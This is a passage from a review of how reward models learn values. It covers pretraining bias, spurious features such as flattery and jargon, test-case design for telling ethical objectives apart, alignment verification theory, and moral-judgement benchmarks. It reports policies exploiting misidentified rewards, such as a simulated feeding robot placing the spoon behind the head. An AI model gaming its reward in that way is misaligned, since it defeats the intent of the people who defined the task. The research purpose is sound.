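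In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the first snapshot, after 1,000 training steps. It then narrowed as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for words like "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision". But the ranks settled about a third of the way through training, before the models had trained on all the comparisons once, and the gap never closed.

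| Base models | Comparisons | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed early, then stayed open |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Smaller with more data |
| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group | More than 630,000 | Still large |

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* estimates that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The source of the data made little difference. In an exploratory test, models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their gap with the Llama model seemed, if anything, to widen during the Skywork run. The models in the last row are a special case because their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability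 to produce text, which may also have preserved its values.

These runs are good evidence that the base model influences what a reward model learns, but weaker evidence of how much data it takes to remove that influence. Every run made two passes over its data, so the runs with more data also had more training steps, and the Unified Feedback results don't separate the two effects. The trained models were also small, and the measurements during training used a single prompt.

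### What one-word answers can show

A token search scores every possible one-token answer to a single prompt, so the tester can't miss a higher-scoring one. Comparisons leave a free constant for each prompt, but it doesn't affect the ranking because all the answers share the same prompt. If two reward models trained on the same comparisons rank "freedom" and "love" in opposite orders, then either the comparisons left that order open or training didn't extract it.

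A single word, however, doesn't describe an outcome. A model that ranks outcomes by total welfare and one that ranks them by average welfare could both give "happiness" their top score, because the word doesn't specify how many people are happy. We also can't infer from a high score for "freedom" how much freedom the model would trade for an extra year of life. Judges usually compare full replies, so a single word's score may depend on features that would matter less in a longer answer. For example, the Gemma-based model that put "LOVE" first also ranked "miraculous" above "miracle", although only "miracle" is a grammatical answer to the question.

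Scoring every longer answer is impractical. With 256,000 tokens, there are about 66 billion two-token answers alone, so Christian and colleagues used a search method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. They found similar patterns in longer answers, though many of the highest-scoring ones were ungrammatical strings with emojis, which any policy would be unlikely to write.

The wording of the question also affects the rankings. "Best" and "greatest" produced very similar rankings, but "worst" didn't simply reverse them. In nine of the ten models, scores for the best thing distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. For the worst thing, five of the ten distinguished more finely among negative words. Christian and colleagues compare this to people choosing between an exciting holiday with serious drawbacks and a plain one without them. People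 tend to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. A tester who asks only for the better of two outcomes might therefore miss how a model treats the bad ones.

These experiments show that pretraining affects which values a reward model rewards in words, but they don't show whether it affects the choice between two ethical objectives. Testing that would require repeating the controlled runs with descriptions of outcomes. Tests on moral dilemmas come closer to testing this.

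### Features that accompany the intended one

Some of the rankings don't seem to reflect values. Volunteers on the ranking website placed "Black people" about 203rd among some 7,500 items, while its average position in the ten reward models was 6,591st. In the search over longer answers, the word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers for both the greatest and the worst thing. A model that regarded a group as bad should score its name highly as an answer for the worst thing. Christian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected replies in the training data, and that the models therefore learned to score them down in any context.

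A feature is spurious if it helps to predict the judges' choices in the training data without being a reason for them. Researchers first studied reliance on such features in games and robotics. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of to get the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same kind of mistake in a model trained on preferences "reward confusion".

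Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated reward misidentification with simulated robots. They defined a true reward for each task and used it to generate more than 52,000 comparisons, so they knew what the reward model should have learned. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

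| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, let $y$ be how far the spoon is in front of the person's mouth. A good feeder minimises the distance $|y|$. But in most of the training runs the spoon approached from the front, where $y$ and $|y|$ are equal, and the reward model learned to favour a low $y$. A spoon behind the head has a negative $y$, so the model scored it higher than a spoon in the mouth. The policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward but −27 under the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129 respectively.

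The learned reward favoured the bad behaviour, so the failure wasn't due to poor training of the policies. More comparisons from the front wouldn't have helped much, because they can't separate $y$ from $|y|$. For the robot that reached for a target, Tien and colleagues also removed irrelevant inputs such as the speed of its joints. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Test accuracy also rose slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the irrelevant inputs, but training hadn't made full use of it.

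Later work found similar errors in reward models for language. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to have more of one feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models, all trained on the Skywork comparisons, scored the pairs.

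The models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average across the five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models'. The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, judges had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because people who know a subject use its technical terms. The models seem to have learned a stronger preference from this slight one.

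The disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5% when the models were also trained on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. Their average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would have shown little of this improvement. But disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had already favoured flattery less than people did.

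In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five recent, high-quality reward models and still found errors related to length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as a bias towards the styles of particular language models. Correcting one feature at a time may not be enough, because a policy can then exploit another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns.

A more general remedy would not require developers to list the unwanted features in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the network's internal state into two parts and compute the score from only one. Training pushes that part to keep only the information needed to predict the judges' choices, and pushes information that predicts those choices out of the other part. The researchers report that the resulting reward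 models are more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery.

This can identify the intended feature when a spurious one predicts the judges' choices less reliably, but not when both predict them equally well, as total and average welfare do when every group has ten members.

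## How can test cases be built that tell candidate objectives apart?

When several objectives fit the training judgements equally well, a tester can find out which one a reward model follows by giving it cases on which they disagree. But a hard case separates only the objectives the tester thought of, and a surprising score may come from the wording of the case and not from its moral content. The following procedure allows for both problems:

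1. List the candidate objectives, including any that the developers hope the model hasn't learned.
2. Describe a range of cases in numbers and work out which option each candidate prefers.
3. Set aside the cases on which all the candidates agree.
4. From the rest, choose a small set in which every two candidates disagree at least once.
5. For each chosen case, write some rewordings and some matched controls, which are versions that change one morally relevant feature and keep the rest.
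6. Score both options in every version with the reward model, as answers to the same prompt. (Training on comparisons leaves scores for different prompts free to shift against each other.)
7. Compare the model's preferences with each candidate's predictions, and look for combinations that no candidate predicts.

### A test with three candidates

Suppose the candidates are total welfare, average welfare, and total welfare with a ban on harming one person to benefit others. The earlier population question, a choice between 10 people at a welfare of 5 and 20 people at 3, separates average welfare from the other two. It can't show whether the model has learned the ban, because neither option harms anyone.

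A question about harm can distinguish a ban on harming people without their consent from the objectives of maximising total or average welfare. For example, six people each have a welfare of 5, and someone could raise five of them to 8 by lowering the sixth to 0 without that person's consent. Should they do it? The total would rise from 30 to 40 and the average from 5 to 6.7, so the answer is no only under the ban.

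| Objective | Better population | Harm the one? |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Larger | Yes |
| Average welfare | Smaller | Yes |
| Total welfare with the ban | Larger | No |

One question with two possible answers can't separate three candidates, so this two-question test is the smallest that works. $k$ such questions have $2^k$ combinations of answers, so ten can separate at most 1,024 candidates. They usually separate fewer, because many questions divide the candidates in the same way. For instance, comparing 10 people at 5 with 40 people at 2 would add nothing to this test.

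A model might also prefer the smaller population and reject the harm. None of the three candidates predicts this combination, so if the model has interpreted the cases correctly, the list was incomplete. Two other objectives would give these answers: average welfare with the same ban, and the welfare of the worst-off person. The worst-off person's welfare is 5 in the smaller population and 3 in the larger one, and it is 5 without the harm and 0 with it.

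The tester can add both rules to the list of candidates and write a new case that separates them. Suppose six people each have a welfare of 3, and a clinic can run either a programme that raises all of them to 5 or one that raises one person to 4 and the others to 8. Neither programme harms anyone, so average welfare with the ban favours the unequal programme (7.3 against 5), while the worst-off rule favours the equal one.

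An unexpected combination of answers shows that the list of candidates is incomplete, but an expected one doesn't show that it is complete, because a rule missing from the list can give the same answers as a candidate. For example, one such rule adds up the fourth root of each person's welfare, so that a gain counts for much more if it goes to someone badly off. This rule ranks the larger population higher, by 26.3 to 15.0. It also ranks leaving everyone at 5 above doing the harm, by 9.0 to 8.4. Total welfare with the ban gives the same two answers, although the fourth-root rule contains no ban.

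### Matched controls

The ban and the fourth-root rule give different answers if we keep the outcomes of the harm question but change how they come about. Suppose the sixth person is ill and will fall to 0 without treatment, and that the treatment would use up the money that could raise the others to 8. The ban no longer applies, because it doesn't count leaving someone untreated as harm. The fourth-root rule depends only on the outcomes, so it still rules out spending the money on the others.

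| Version of the harm question | Total | Average | Total with ban | Fourth roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: lower one person to 0, raise five to 8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Illness: let one person fall to 0, raise five to 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No victim: leave one person at 5, raise five to 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No benefit: lower one person to 0, leave five at 5 | No | No | No | No |

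The last two versions are ordinary cases that test whether the model is responding to the harm at all. If its scores favour "no" even when there is no victim, then its preference for "no" in the original version is poor evidence of a ban. The model might instead penalise unequal outcomes, or give low scores to any plan that interferes in people's lives.

The original question also does not show how strict the ban is. Suppose the model scores an outcome by 0.1 times total welfare and subtracts a penalty $h$ if someone was harmed. With five beneficiaries, total welfare rises by 10, which adds 1 point to the score, so the model refuses if $h$ is above 1. With 20 beneficiaries, it rises by 55, which adds 5.5 points, so a model with a penalty of 5 would accept the harm. If the model still refuses with 1,000 beneficiaries, $h$ is above 299.5. No number of such questions can show that the ban is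 absolute, so the tester should report the largest benefit at which the model refused.

Writing controls by hand is slow and can introduce small, unintended differences between versions. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to fill in a template instead. Each story has an agent, an action, a harm and a benefit. The template varies whether the harm is a means to the benefit or a side effect, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. This gives eight versions of each of 50 stories.

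In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which means closing it to residents for a while. In another version, a city mandate would close the park anyway. A reward model that scores actions based only on results should then rate renovating higher relative to not renovating, because the park closes either way. If the difference between the two scores doesn't change, the model is either penalising Noor's part in the closure or failing to account for the mandate.

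Controls like these work only if the versions differ in the way their labels say. Fränken and colleagues had 80 people rate the harms and benefits in ten of the stories, and found no clear difference in the ratings between the "means" and "side effect" versions. If moral judgements differ between those versions, it is therefore unlikely to be because the harm seems worse in one of them. Another 100 people judged the acts themselves, and found harm slightly less permissible when it was a means and when it was avoidable.

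One reason may be that the stories don't always create the contrast they are meant to. The "means" version of Noor's story says the renovation is a means to better facilities and requires closing the park. But the closure isn't what improves the facilities, so it is arguably still a side effect. The language model also had trouble distinguishing means from side effects when it wrote both versions at once, so the researchers generated them separately and supervised that stage. Someone testing a reward model for a ban on using people as a means would need to read the stories to check that they match their labels.

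### Value alignment verification

The test with three candidates assumes a finite list of objectives. If an objective is a weighted sum of known features, there are infinitely many candidates, one for each choice of weights, but a short test can still be enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) work out when it is. They imagine a test, like a driving test, that a person could give any robot to check that it acts on the right values. They call a robot aligned in an environment if its behaviour there is optimal under the person's reward function.

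A robot's reward function can make the right behaviour optimal without ensuring that the robot chooses it. For example, a reward function that gives everything a score of 0 makes every behaviour optimal, so a robot with this function might do the right thing or anything else. Brown and colleagues call the set of reward functions that make a behaviour optimal the *consistent reward set* of that behaviour. The all-zero function belongs to this set for every behaviour, so checking that a reward function is in the set isn't enough to show that the robot will do the right thing.

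The test therefore has to use a smaller set, the *aligned reward set*. It contains a reward function $R'$ only if every policy that is optimal under $R'$ is also optimal under the person's reward function $R$:

$$\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R).$$

For example, suppose the intended objective is total welfare, and a reward model again gives total welfare a weight of $w_T$ and average welfare a weight of $w_A$. Two questions that total welfare settles give two conditions on the weights:

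$$10w_T + w_A > 0 \quad \text{(10 people at 5 beat 10 at 4)},$$
$$10w_T - 2w_A > 0 \quad \text{(20 people at 3 beat 10 at 5)}.$$

If we plot $w_T$ and $w_A$ on the axes of a graph, each condition restricts the weights to one side of a line through the origin. With more than two weights, the region on one side is called a half-space. Weights of $w_T = 1$ and $w_A = 5$ lie exactly on the second line. A model with these weights gives the two populations equal scores, so a policy could choose either. The inequalities are strict to exclude such ties.

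For an agent that acts over many steps, Brown and colleagues replace the features of an outcome with the features that the agent can expect to collect over time. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of features if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as the person would want. The robot passes if its weights $w'$ satisfy

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

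for every state, every action $a$ that is best by the person's values, and every action $b$ that isn't. They prove that any robot that passes is aligned, provided it chooses the best action by its own reward function. The reverse can fail. If a person regards two actions as equally good and a third as worse, a robot that ranks the third between them will always take a good action, but it fails the test.

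Many of these conditions are redundant, and linear programming can remove them. In the welfare example, any weights that satisfy the two conditions above also make 20 people at 4 beat 10 at 5, because

$$30w_T - w_A = \tfrac{4}{3}(10w_T - 2w_A) + \tfrac{5}{3}(10w_T + w_A).$$

So the tester can leave that question out, but it is a good check on the assumptions. If a model passes the two original questions and fails this one, its scores can't be a weighted sum of total and average welfare.

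Passing the test guarantees alignment only for the choices it covers. A model with $w_T = 1$ and $w_A = 4$ meets both conditions, but prefers 10 people at 5 to 11 people at 4.6, even though the second group has the higher total (50.6 against 50). This does no harm if a policy never faces such a choice, but guaranteeing alignment on it would require another condition.

The number of questions the tester needs depends on what they can ask. In the table, $k$ is the number of features and $d$ is the largest number of states a single action can lead to.

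| What the tester can ask for | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 |
| The reward of a chosen state | At most $k$ |
| The long-run value of chosen states and actions | At most $k(d+1)$ |
| Which of two courses of events the robot prefers | Grows logarithmically with the precision required |
| Which action the robot takes | No finite number gives certainty |

Rewards are enough because each one gives a linear equation for the weights, as the percentages of judges did earlier. Actions aren't enough if the tester knows nothing else about the robot, because the robot might be choosing at random. A robot that picks the right action half the time by chance will still be right ten times in a row in about one test in a thousand.

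Some of the resulting tests are very short. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot on an island gets 50 points for reaching its goal, loses 1 point for each square of land it crosses, and loses 50 for entering the water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational robot. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more land, and the other checks that it prefers land to water.

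People usually can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's preferences. In a driving simulation with an artificial judge, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. A pilot with human preferences reached 72% accuracy. The researchers present the pilot only as a first attempt, and its accuracy is far from enough to prove alignment.

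They also prove that two queries can be enough to test a robot across an unlimited number of environments. The tester wants to know whether the robot will perform within a given tolerance of optimal in every environment that has the same states and intended reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ. Two queries are enough if the tester can construct any environment, even when the reward function isn't a weighted sum of known features. However, each query reveals the robot's entire optimal policy in a constructed environment, meaning what it would do in every state. With a million states, two queries reveal two million decisions, so the result is little help in estimating how many separate moral questions a tester would have to ask.

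The assumptions of these theorems are also hard to meet with a reward model for language. The theorems assume that a robot is rational, which lets the tester infer from its answers what it will do in new situations. A reward model doesn't act, but the tester must similarly assume that the weights behind its test answers also produce its scores elsewhere. This assumption fails if a different wording changes those scores.

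The tester and the robot must also share the same features. The usual reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state, of which there may be thousands. Anyone with a copy of the model can read off the weights, but nobody knows how to write "total welfare" as a combination of those numbers, so the tester has no conditions to check the weights against. Brown and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask people about features it lacks, and that imperfectly matched features might still give a useful approximate test. In practice, the tester has to put cases into words and compare scores.

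### Different values or a misread case?

A reward model can misread a case described in words. If it prefers 10 people at 5 to 20 people at 3, it may have learned average welfare, or it may have overlooked the number of people. Controls can also help detect misreadings. A model that prefers 20 people at 3 to 20 people at 5 has almost certainly misread something, because every candidate objective ranks the second group higher. The tester can also score true and false statements about the case, such as which group is larger. Developers generally train reward models to prefer correct answers, so a model that scores the false statement higher has probably misread the case.

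Negation gives a more exact check. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked language models (not reward models) to agree or disagree with statements about 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford an operation for his daughter and could easily rob a store. Half of the basic statements had the form "He should rob the store" and half had the form "He should not rob the store". If a model agrees with the first form at a rate of $p_0$ and with the second at a rate of $p_1$, then, leaving aside acts that are merely permissible, a coherent model should have

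$$p_0 + p_1 = 1.$$

The four smallest open models in the study agreed with about 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements. A researcher who used only the "should not" statements and counted disagreement as support for the action would have reported 77% support.

The same check works on a reward model. Let $d_0$ be the score for "agree" minus the score for "disagree" after the "should" statement, and let $d_1$ be the same difference after the "should not" statement. Under the logistic function, the two rates add up to 1 exactly when $d_1 = -d_0$. If they don't, we can split the answers into two parts:

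$$\text{verdict} = \frac{d_0 - d_1}{2}, \qquad \text{tendency to agree} = \frac{d_0 + d_1}{2}.$$

If $d_0 = 1.5$ and $d_1 = 0.5$, the verdict is 0.5 in favour of the action, and the model's general tendency to agree is 1 point. If the tester had used only the negated statement, the model would have seemed to oppose the action.

An act can also be permissible without being required, so someone could coherently disagree with both statements. Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of the models' full responses, and only 1 of 198 responses took this position. But the readers judged that 39 of the 102 answers counted as support for the action under the agree-or-disagree format didn't support it. Asking which of two options is better avoids the ambiguity about permissible acts, and the tester can then swap the order of the options instead of adding "not".

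A few reworded questions will nearly always produce slightly different scores, so the tester needs to know when the differences are too large to be chance. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, use a paired test for this. For each pair of answers, they calculate the reward model's confidence in the better answer, $M_i = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, and then its confidence $M_i'$ after a change such as replacing words with synonyms. The drop is $\Delta_i = M_i - M_i'$. If the change makes no systematic difference, each drop is as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs of the drops at random many times, and counts how often the result shows a decline at least as strong as the real one. With $B$ random flips, of which $c$ are at least that strong, the p-value is

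$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

For example, suppose confidence falls in all eight versions of a case. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign signs to the drops, and only the original assignment gives a decline this strong, so the p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004.

With enough cases, even a tiny drop will be statistically significant. Zang and colleagues therefore calculate an effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. They count a model as unreliable only if this exceeds a margin set by the user. They test ten kinds of change, including typing errors, irrelevant web links, longer answers and translation. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so they also adjust the thresholds to limit the share of false alarms among the problems they report. In their tests of 26 reward models on general questions, synonyms and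 translation did the most damage in ordinary conversation. This is a good reason not to trust a single wording of a moral case.

The method requires a known better answer, but hard cases have no agreed label. The tester should therefore choose a candidate objective in advance and measure the model's confidence in the answer that objective favours. If the tester instead used whichever answer the model preferred in the original wording, the test would show a decline even if rewording did no particular harm, because a preference that is partly luck tends to shrink on a second try.

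The test also detects only an average decline. If rewording raises confidence by 0.4 in half the cases and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, the average drop is 0 and the model passes, although many of its preferences may have reversed. Counting the reversals would show whether this had happened.

A preference that persists through rewording, negation and controls is good evidence of a difference in values, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can misread a case the same way every time. For instance, a model that judges outcomes only by total welfare might read "a welfare of 3 each" as a total of 3 for the group, and so prefer the smaller population in every wording.

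### Holding out whole requirements

All of these tests use cases designed with particular candidates in mind. Developers more often test a reward model on comparisons held out at random from the training data. Such a test set has the same gaps as the training set. For example, if every training comparison is between groups of ten, every test comparison is too.

In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose holding out whole requirements instead of random examples. A requirement consists of a loss that measures one kind of failure, a set of cases to measure it on, and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to imitate human drivers closely on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in hazardous situations. For a moral reward model, one might be to give the same verdict whatever the people's names are,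 and another to refuse to harm one person for a small benefit to others.

The developers train the model on some requirements and test it on new ones. They score it by the share of requirements it fails. Exceeding a requirement doesn't improve the score, so better imitation on ordinary roads can't compensate for more collisions. A rare hazard can count as much as an everyday situation, so a hard case that would barely change accuracy on an ordinary test set can make the model fail a requirement.

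Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough. Suppose we want to rule out a model that misses its threshold by more than $\gamma$ on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all requirements, and we accept a probability $\delta$ of passing such a model by mistake. Losses range from 0 to 1. It is enough to draw

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil \text{ requirements, with } \left\lceil \frac{\log 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil \text{ cases for each,}$$

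and to pass the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this means 60 requirements with 35 cases each, or 2,100 cases. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.01 takes 600 requirements and 21,000 cases. A good model can still fail, since if its true loss is exactly at the threshold, chance alone may push the measured loss above it.

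The guarantee covers only the collection the requirements are drawn from. If none of those requirements involves a change in population size, a model can pass all 60 whether it follows total or average welfare. Even if 1% do, a random draw of 60 will miss them all 55% of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that many near-duplicate requirements could leave important aspects of the task untested. They suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but note that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test. They also leave open how many requirements a model must train on before it does well on new ones.

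Each requirement also includes a view about which answers are right. The method can therefore show that a model falls short of the developers' intended values, but a tester would still need a case like the population question to identify the objective the model learned instead.

### Recovering a reward function from behaviour

Sometimes the tester can see only the policy trained on the reward model. They can then use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the policy's behaviour. For a language model, the tester can collect answers to the same prompts from before and after training, assume that the later answers score higher, and fit a new reward model to these pairs. As with human comparisons, many different reward functions will usually fit.

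In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to narrow down the candidate reward functions by concentrating on "failures", which are pairs of answers that the fitted reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. In one version of their method, a second component of the reward model trains only on the failures and has to separate the two answers by a larger margin than usual. They prove that this leaves fewer reward functions that meet all the constraints.

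Narrowing the set of reward functions helps only if the true one remains in it. If two answers were about equally good by the original reward, requiring a large difference between them excludes that reward. The proof doesn't address this, since any stricter constraint shrinks the set, whether or not the constraint is correct.

The experiments suggest that the concern is a real one. Patel and colleagues trained small language models to avoid toxic language, using a known reward, and then tried to recover that reward from 20,000 pairs of answers. They measured how well the recovered reward classified answers (the F1 score, where higher is better), and how far its scores were from the true reward after removing differences in scale and offset (the STARC distance, where lower is better). These are the results for the version based on maximum entropy:

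| Method | F1 score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from small margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failures found from true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

When the method used small margins to identify failures, it classified answers better but recovered a reward further from the true one. According to the paper's text, this variant had the lowest distance, but the paper's own table contradicts that. Using true labels brought the recovered reward closer, but a tester doesn't have those labels for a disputed moral case. In a separate test, the researchers trained a language model on a recovered reward, and its rate of toxic answers fell to about 6%, compared with 9% with the standard method and 4% with the true reward. The recovered reward was therefore useful for reducing toxicity, but this doesn't show that it matched the true reward.

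A near-tie in scores doesn't necessarily tell candidate objectives apart. Ten people at a welfare of 5 and ten at 5.01 score almost equally under both total and average welfare, but both objectives rank the second group higher, so the comparison can't separate them. To identify the objective behind a policy, a tester would do better to fit several reward functions that explain its behaviour equally well, search for prompts on which they rank answers differently, and see which answers the policy gives.

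## What have tests of models trained on moral judgements found?

The best-known tests of models trained on moral judgements measure how often a model agrees with people, or describe its answers. They rarely use cases chosen to separate candidate objectives. The tests also cover classifiers, which label an act right or wrong, reward models, which score it, and language models, which answer in words. A finding about one kind of model may not hold for another. For example, a reward model may accurately reflect disagreement among judges by predicting that 80% of them will choose an option, while a language model trained to maximise its scores might choose that option every time.

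### Classifiers of moral verdicts

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced the ETHICS dataset, which contains over 130,000 examples, most of them written by crowd workers. They trained four language models on its five tasks, and gave a fifth, GPT-3, a few examples in its prompt instead. ALBERT-xxlarge did best on average:

| Task | What the model judges | Ordinary test | Hard test | Guessing |
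|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 85.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 59.9% | 38.2% | 6.3% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | 64.1% | 37.2% | 6.3% |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour | 64.1% | 37.8% | 8.2% |
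| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | 81.9% | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| Average | | 71.0% | 47.9% | 24.2% |

The averages make the gap between the test sets look larger than it is, because in justice, deontology and virtue a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a group correctly. If errors were independent, 64.1% on groups of four would correspond to about 89% on single examples, and 37.2% to about 78%.

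To build the hard set, Hendrycks and colleagues trained compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 80% of the candidate examples, tested them on the other 20%, repeated this with different splits, and kept the examples with the highest average loss. They aimed to remove examples that a model can solve from superficial cues, but the remaining examples are hardest for models like the two used to select them. BERT-base and GPT-3 do about equally well on the ordinary utilitarianism examples (73.4% and 73.7%). On the hard ones, BERT-base falls to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-3 falls only to 64.8%. GPT-3 may also have had less opportunity to pick up misleading cues, since it wasn't trained on the dataset.

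A low score on the hard set doesn't show that a model has learned the wrong ethical objective. Nearly all of ETHICS consists of ordinary cases, on which the usual candidate objectives give the same judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and discarded examples on which the people checking the labels disagreed too much. For the long scenarios, which come from Reddit, they required 95% of the votes to agree.

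The utilitarianism task comes closest to reward modelling. The model scores each situation and, like a reward model, is trained with a logistic loss on the difference between two scores. One pair compares eating a sour apple with eating a capsule of laundry detergent. But the scores only track how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. They could be either added up or averaged across people, so even a perfect result would leave open which of those objectives a model follows.

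Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 scenarios on which Reddit users were split, and checked whether three of the models were less certain about these than about the clear ones. Given one disputed and one clear scenario, the models were less certain about the disputed one only 53% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Small changes in wording also affected predictions. BERT-base gave a 55% probability that advising "Lauren" to be sterilised to improve the gene pool was clearly wrong, but 46% when the name was "Ruth".

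Jiang and colleagues trained the classifier Delphi on crowdsourced judgements from five data sources, including ETHICS. They showed that it rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that this doesn't reveal a moral theory, because utilitarians and their opponents agree that killing four is worse but disagree about whether killing one to save four is acceptable at all.

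Fraser and colleagues adapted three psychological questionnaires to Delphi's input format. Delphi's answers gave the most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, and the least to loyalty. On a scale that measures utilitarian attitudes, its answers agreed with every scenario about treating all people's welfare as equally important, and with none about harming someone for the greater good. These answers fit an objective of maximising total welfare with a ban on harming one person to benefit others, but they would also fit several other objectives that include such a ban.

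The researchers conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles of the groups its annotators came from. Most annotators were probably crowd workers in the United States, who tend to be younger and more liberal than the general population, and other research has found that such people emphasise autonomy, care and fairness. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the annotators never took the questionnaires and several of the data sources didn't record who they were. Delphi's questionnaire scores also aren't quite comparable with people's. In one part of the questionnaires, Delphi agreed with all the statements and rejected nearly all their opposites, so the researchers had to measure how consistently it also rejected milder versions of the opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history".

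Later studies mostly test general-purpose language models, which can both label a dilemma and discuss it. Researchers still use ETHICS as a source of scenarios and comparisons.

### A readable rule for the Moral Machine choices

Questionnaire scores summarise a model's verdicts but don't give a rule for predicting them. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, describe a way to find one. They used 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine experiment, in which an empty self-driving car has to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted two models to the same choices, neither of which is a language model. One is a neural network with over 3,000 parameters, which they used only for its predictions. The other is a readable model that scores the saving of each side by

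$$v = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m.$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ (such as girls, doctors or dogs) on that side, and $u_i$ is the value of each. The variable $f_m$ is 1 if principle $m$ applies to the side and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_m$ is that principle's weight. The chance that someone saves the left side is $\sigma(v_{\text{left}} - v_{\text{right}})$, so this is a Bradley–Terry model with a score simple enough to interpret.

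The readable model began with two principles, a penalty for a side that the car must swerve to save and a penalty for a side that is crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues then looked for the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. In one of these, the car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally, and could swerve and hit an animal instead. Of 2,541 people, 30% chose to kill the human. The network predicted 27% and the readable model 70%, because its two penalties outweighed the extra value of a human. To match the network here, the human's side would need another 1.8 points if nothing else changed. The researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals, fitted the model again, and went on to the next large disagreement.

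They compared the readable model with the network because its largest disagreements with the raw data were often due to noise in the data. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice. The network predicted 17%, which is much more believable. Comparing against the network works only if there are enough data for it to have learned the real pattern. On small samples, the simple models predicted better than the network.

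After four rounds the readable model was as accurate as the network on dilemmas that neither had trained on:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
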